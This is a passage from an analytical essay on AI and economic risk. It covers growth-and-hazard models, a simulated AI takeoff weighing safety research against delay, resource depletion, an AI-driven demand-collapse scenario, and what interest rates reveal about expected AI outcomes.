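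Policy might also fail to respond to growing danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however dangerous technology becomes. Civilization then has a chance of lasting if technology advances slowly enough, but if it advances faster, the danger outgrows the safety measures and a catastrophe becomes certain. This objection is serious because they cite research arguing that governments spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophes.

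The hazard may also come from developing new technology. Gan calls this step hazard, as opposed to the state hazard of living with an existing system. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, faster progress only makes the risk come sooner, and stopping before the dangerous experiments is safest. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, faster progress raises the total risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a policy response can make faster progress safer again. This result depends partly on assuming that one safety measure can protect against many experiments. That assumption is reasonable for a system that detects new diseases in wastewater, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory needs.

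Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in their 2025 version that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the newer work saying that this rate can still be finite, because faster growth reduces state risk but can increase the risk from experiments.

David Thorstad objected that the 2020 model linked risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. *High risk, low reward*, a summary of his argument, reports that he still considered the model the best case for expecting today's dangers to be temporary. The 2024 model answers this objection by linking risk directly to technology, but it still assumes a society that values safety correctly and acts on it.

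An AI takeoff might leave too little time for growing wealth to make people safer. In the simulation, the hazard takes about a century to peak, but Gan models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. During the takeoff, a company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and making AI more capable. A regulator wants to keep the hazard close to 1% a month without delaying development by more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up.

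By the end of the takeoff, the hazard without additional safety research would be about 57 times the regulator's limit. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the company's computing power goes to safety, so the halvings would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both requirements.

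Gan also compares a full-speed takeoff, which has a 75% chance of catastrophe, with a plan that does safety research before developing more capable AI. The delayed plan lowers the chance to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which it meets both requirements. Under this plan, customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to that group's judgements. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so the comparison shows why that measurement matters but does not predict the benefit of a delay.

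### Growth that uses up natural resources

Growth itself can also cause a collapse, without any bad luck. Roodman considers a version of his growth model in which production depletes natural resources. The feedback that speeds up growth also speeds up depletion, so output can accelerate and then collapse instead of reaching infinity.

His small example of an economy that reinvests in every input shows how abrupt this could be. In it, output rises from 1 to 4 and then to 36 in three generations. We can add an invented natural resource to the example. The economy starts with 100 units of the resource, uses up one for every unit of output, and produces in proportion to how much is left. Output in the first three generations is then 1, 4 and 34, almost as before, and 61 of the 100 units remain. At its new size, the economy could produce 967 units of output in the fourth generation, but that would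 take almost 16 times as much of the resource as is left, so production stops early in that generation.

Unlike in the hazard example, anyone who measures the remaining resource and knows how fast its use is accelerating could see this collapse coming. Real economies may also avoid it by finding substitutes or using less of a resource as its price rises. Roodman treats the model's tendency to explode as a sign that humanity's long-run path is unstable. He thinks output might someday spike or plunge, but he doesn't forecast a collapse.

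### An economic crisis that AI could cause

AI could also cause a deep recession while working as intended and remaining under human control. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes how productivity could rise while lost wages reduce demand. In this scenario, people survive to rebuild the economy. Chen presents it as a stress test rather than a forecast.

The crisis begins when companies replace workers with AI to save money. Those workers buy less, so other companies sell less and replace more of their own workers. Each company benefits from cutting its costs but ignores how its cuts reduce other companies' sales. Chen calls this the displacement spiral.

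Demand falls because workers spend more of their income than owners of capital do. Chen assumes that people spend 85 cents of each dollar of wages and 15 cents of each dollar of capital income. With 56% of income going to workers, consumption is 0.85 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.44, or 54% of output. If the workers' share fell to 40%, consumption would be 43% of output. Total output would have to rise by 26% to keep consumption from falling.

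In such an economy, GDP, productivity and profits can all rise while most people's incomes don't. Chen calls the gap between output growth and wage growth "ghost GDP". The effect is smaller if owners spend more. Chen acknowledges that most estimates of their spending are 30 to 40 cents per dollar. At 35 cents, output would have to rise by only about 15%.

Two other mechanisms add to the damage. AI agents that compare prices and switch suppliers for customers would reduce the profits of companies that benefit from people's lack of time or information, such as travel-booking sites. And the top fifth of earners, whose office jobs are especially exposed to AI, account for 47% to 65% of US consumer spending, and many of them have large mortgages. In one of Chen's calculations, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times the required debt payments has a 2% chance of default in a year. A permanent 20%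 pay cut raises that to 18%, and a 30% cut to 40%. Such defaults would threaten the whole banking system only if many borrowers lost income together, permanently, and couldn't renegotiate their loans.

Chen simulates three rates of AI progress without any government response:

| Yearly growth in AI capability | Effect over ten years |
|---|---|
| 5% | Workers' share of income declines gradually, as it has in the past |
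| 20% | Consumption falls by 5% to 12% |
| 40% | Consumption falls by 15% to 30% |

For comparison, US consumption fell by 5% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. When Chen ran 2,000 simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the median outcome was benign, because new kinds of work absorbed the displaced workers. About 14% of the simulations produced a demand shortfall of more than 30%. The 14% figure depends on the ranges Chen chose for the assumptions, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

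### The threshold and the offsetting forces

Chen distinguishes three possible outcomes. If AI creates work for people faster than it replaces them, workers' share of income holds steady or rises. If it replaces them somewhat faster, their share falls and then settles at a lower level. Above a threshold rate of AI progress, the spiral feeds itself until their share reaches zero. The threshold is

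f·((1 − bc)/(bc))·(1 + ρ/(df))

Here f measures how strongly companies replace workers as AI improves (0.15 in Chen's calibration), b is the strength of the feedback from weak demand (0.30), c is the share of wages that people spend (0.85), d is the share of suitable tasks that companies eventually automate (0.80), and ρ is the rate at which new work appears (at least 0.002).

These values put the threshold at about 45% a year, yet Chen calls the 40% scenario explosive, which contradicts the formula. The proof's stability equation also contradicts the text, because it implies that replacing workers more readily makes the economy more stable. The threshold is also hard to compare with real AI progress, since tenfold yearly growth in METR's time horizon, roughly the current rate, doesn't mean that AI capability in Chen's sense grows by 900% a year. The mechanism is plausible, but the threshold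 is too unreliable to use as a warning line.

Several forces could stop the spiral. AI may create new jobs, as earlier technologies did, and increase demand for workers in jobs it can assist with but can't do alone. Cheaper goods and services would let people buy more with the same wages, although their mortgage payments wouldn't fall. Licensing rules and customers' trust would protect some companies from AI competitors.

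Governments could also replace lost income. In the 20% scenario, transfers worth 10% of output that begin within six months keep workers' share of income above 40%. Transfers of 3% that begin after more than two years come too late to prevent an unprecedented crisis. New programmes usually take one to three years to set up, according to Chen, and retraining takes longer.

Chen's feedback also runs only through consumer spending. In the growth models described earlier, owners invest the income they don't consume in more machines, and building those machines creates demand too. A boom in data centres and robot factories could therefore keep total spending high, though it would not by itself restore the income of people who had lost their jobs.

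The evidence so far is weak. Chen compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI. But wages in those groups also grew more slowly from 2015 to 2019, before modern chatbots existed. The additional slowdown after 2019 is too small to distinguish from chance, and employment showed no clear relationship with exposure.

### Whether markets would give a warning

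Interest rates could reveal a danger that output figures hide. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. In both cases, borrowers must offer more to attract savings. A standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

interest rate = impatience + γ × expected consumption growth + hazard

Suppose that impatience is 1% a year and γ is 1. If consumption grows by 2% a year and there is no hazard, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people expect growth of 10%, but also if they expect growth of 2% and a hazard of 8% a year. Investors might therefore be able to tell from interest rates that something extraordinary is coming, but not whether it will be good or bad.

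Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. In early 2023 they concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect either a growth explosion or an AI catastrophe within about 30 years. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term US interest rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. This suggests that investors came to expect less consumption growth, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome in either direction.

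Interest rates are evidence of what investors believed at the time, not of the actual risk. In the hazard example, investors would demand about 20 percentage points of extra interest by year 10 if they knew about the danger, and nothing extra if they didn't. They also have limited reason to find out, because someone who correctly predicts extinction can profit only if other investors come to agree, and rates rise, while there is still time to spend the money. Rates can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as heavy government borrowing.

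Share prices are even harder to interpret. A boom raises expected profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and a catastrophe would end those profits. High share prices for AI companies could therefore reflect hopes of a lasting boom or of a few very profitable years.

Markets are more likely to anticipate an economic crisis, because investors who predict it correctly will live to profit from it. The signs would also differ, with weak expected consumption growth lowering safe interest rates and fear of default raising the rates that risky companies pay. Chen expects these signs to appear in publicly traded debt months before they appear in private lending funds, which usually report the value of their loans 60 to 90 days late and often estimate it with models rather than market prices.
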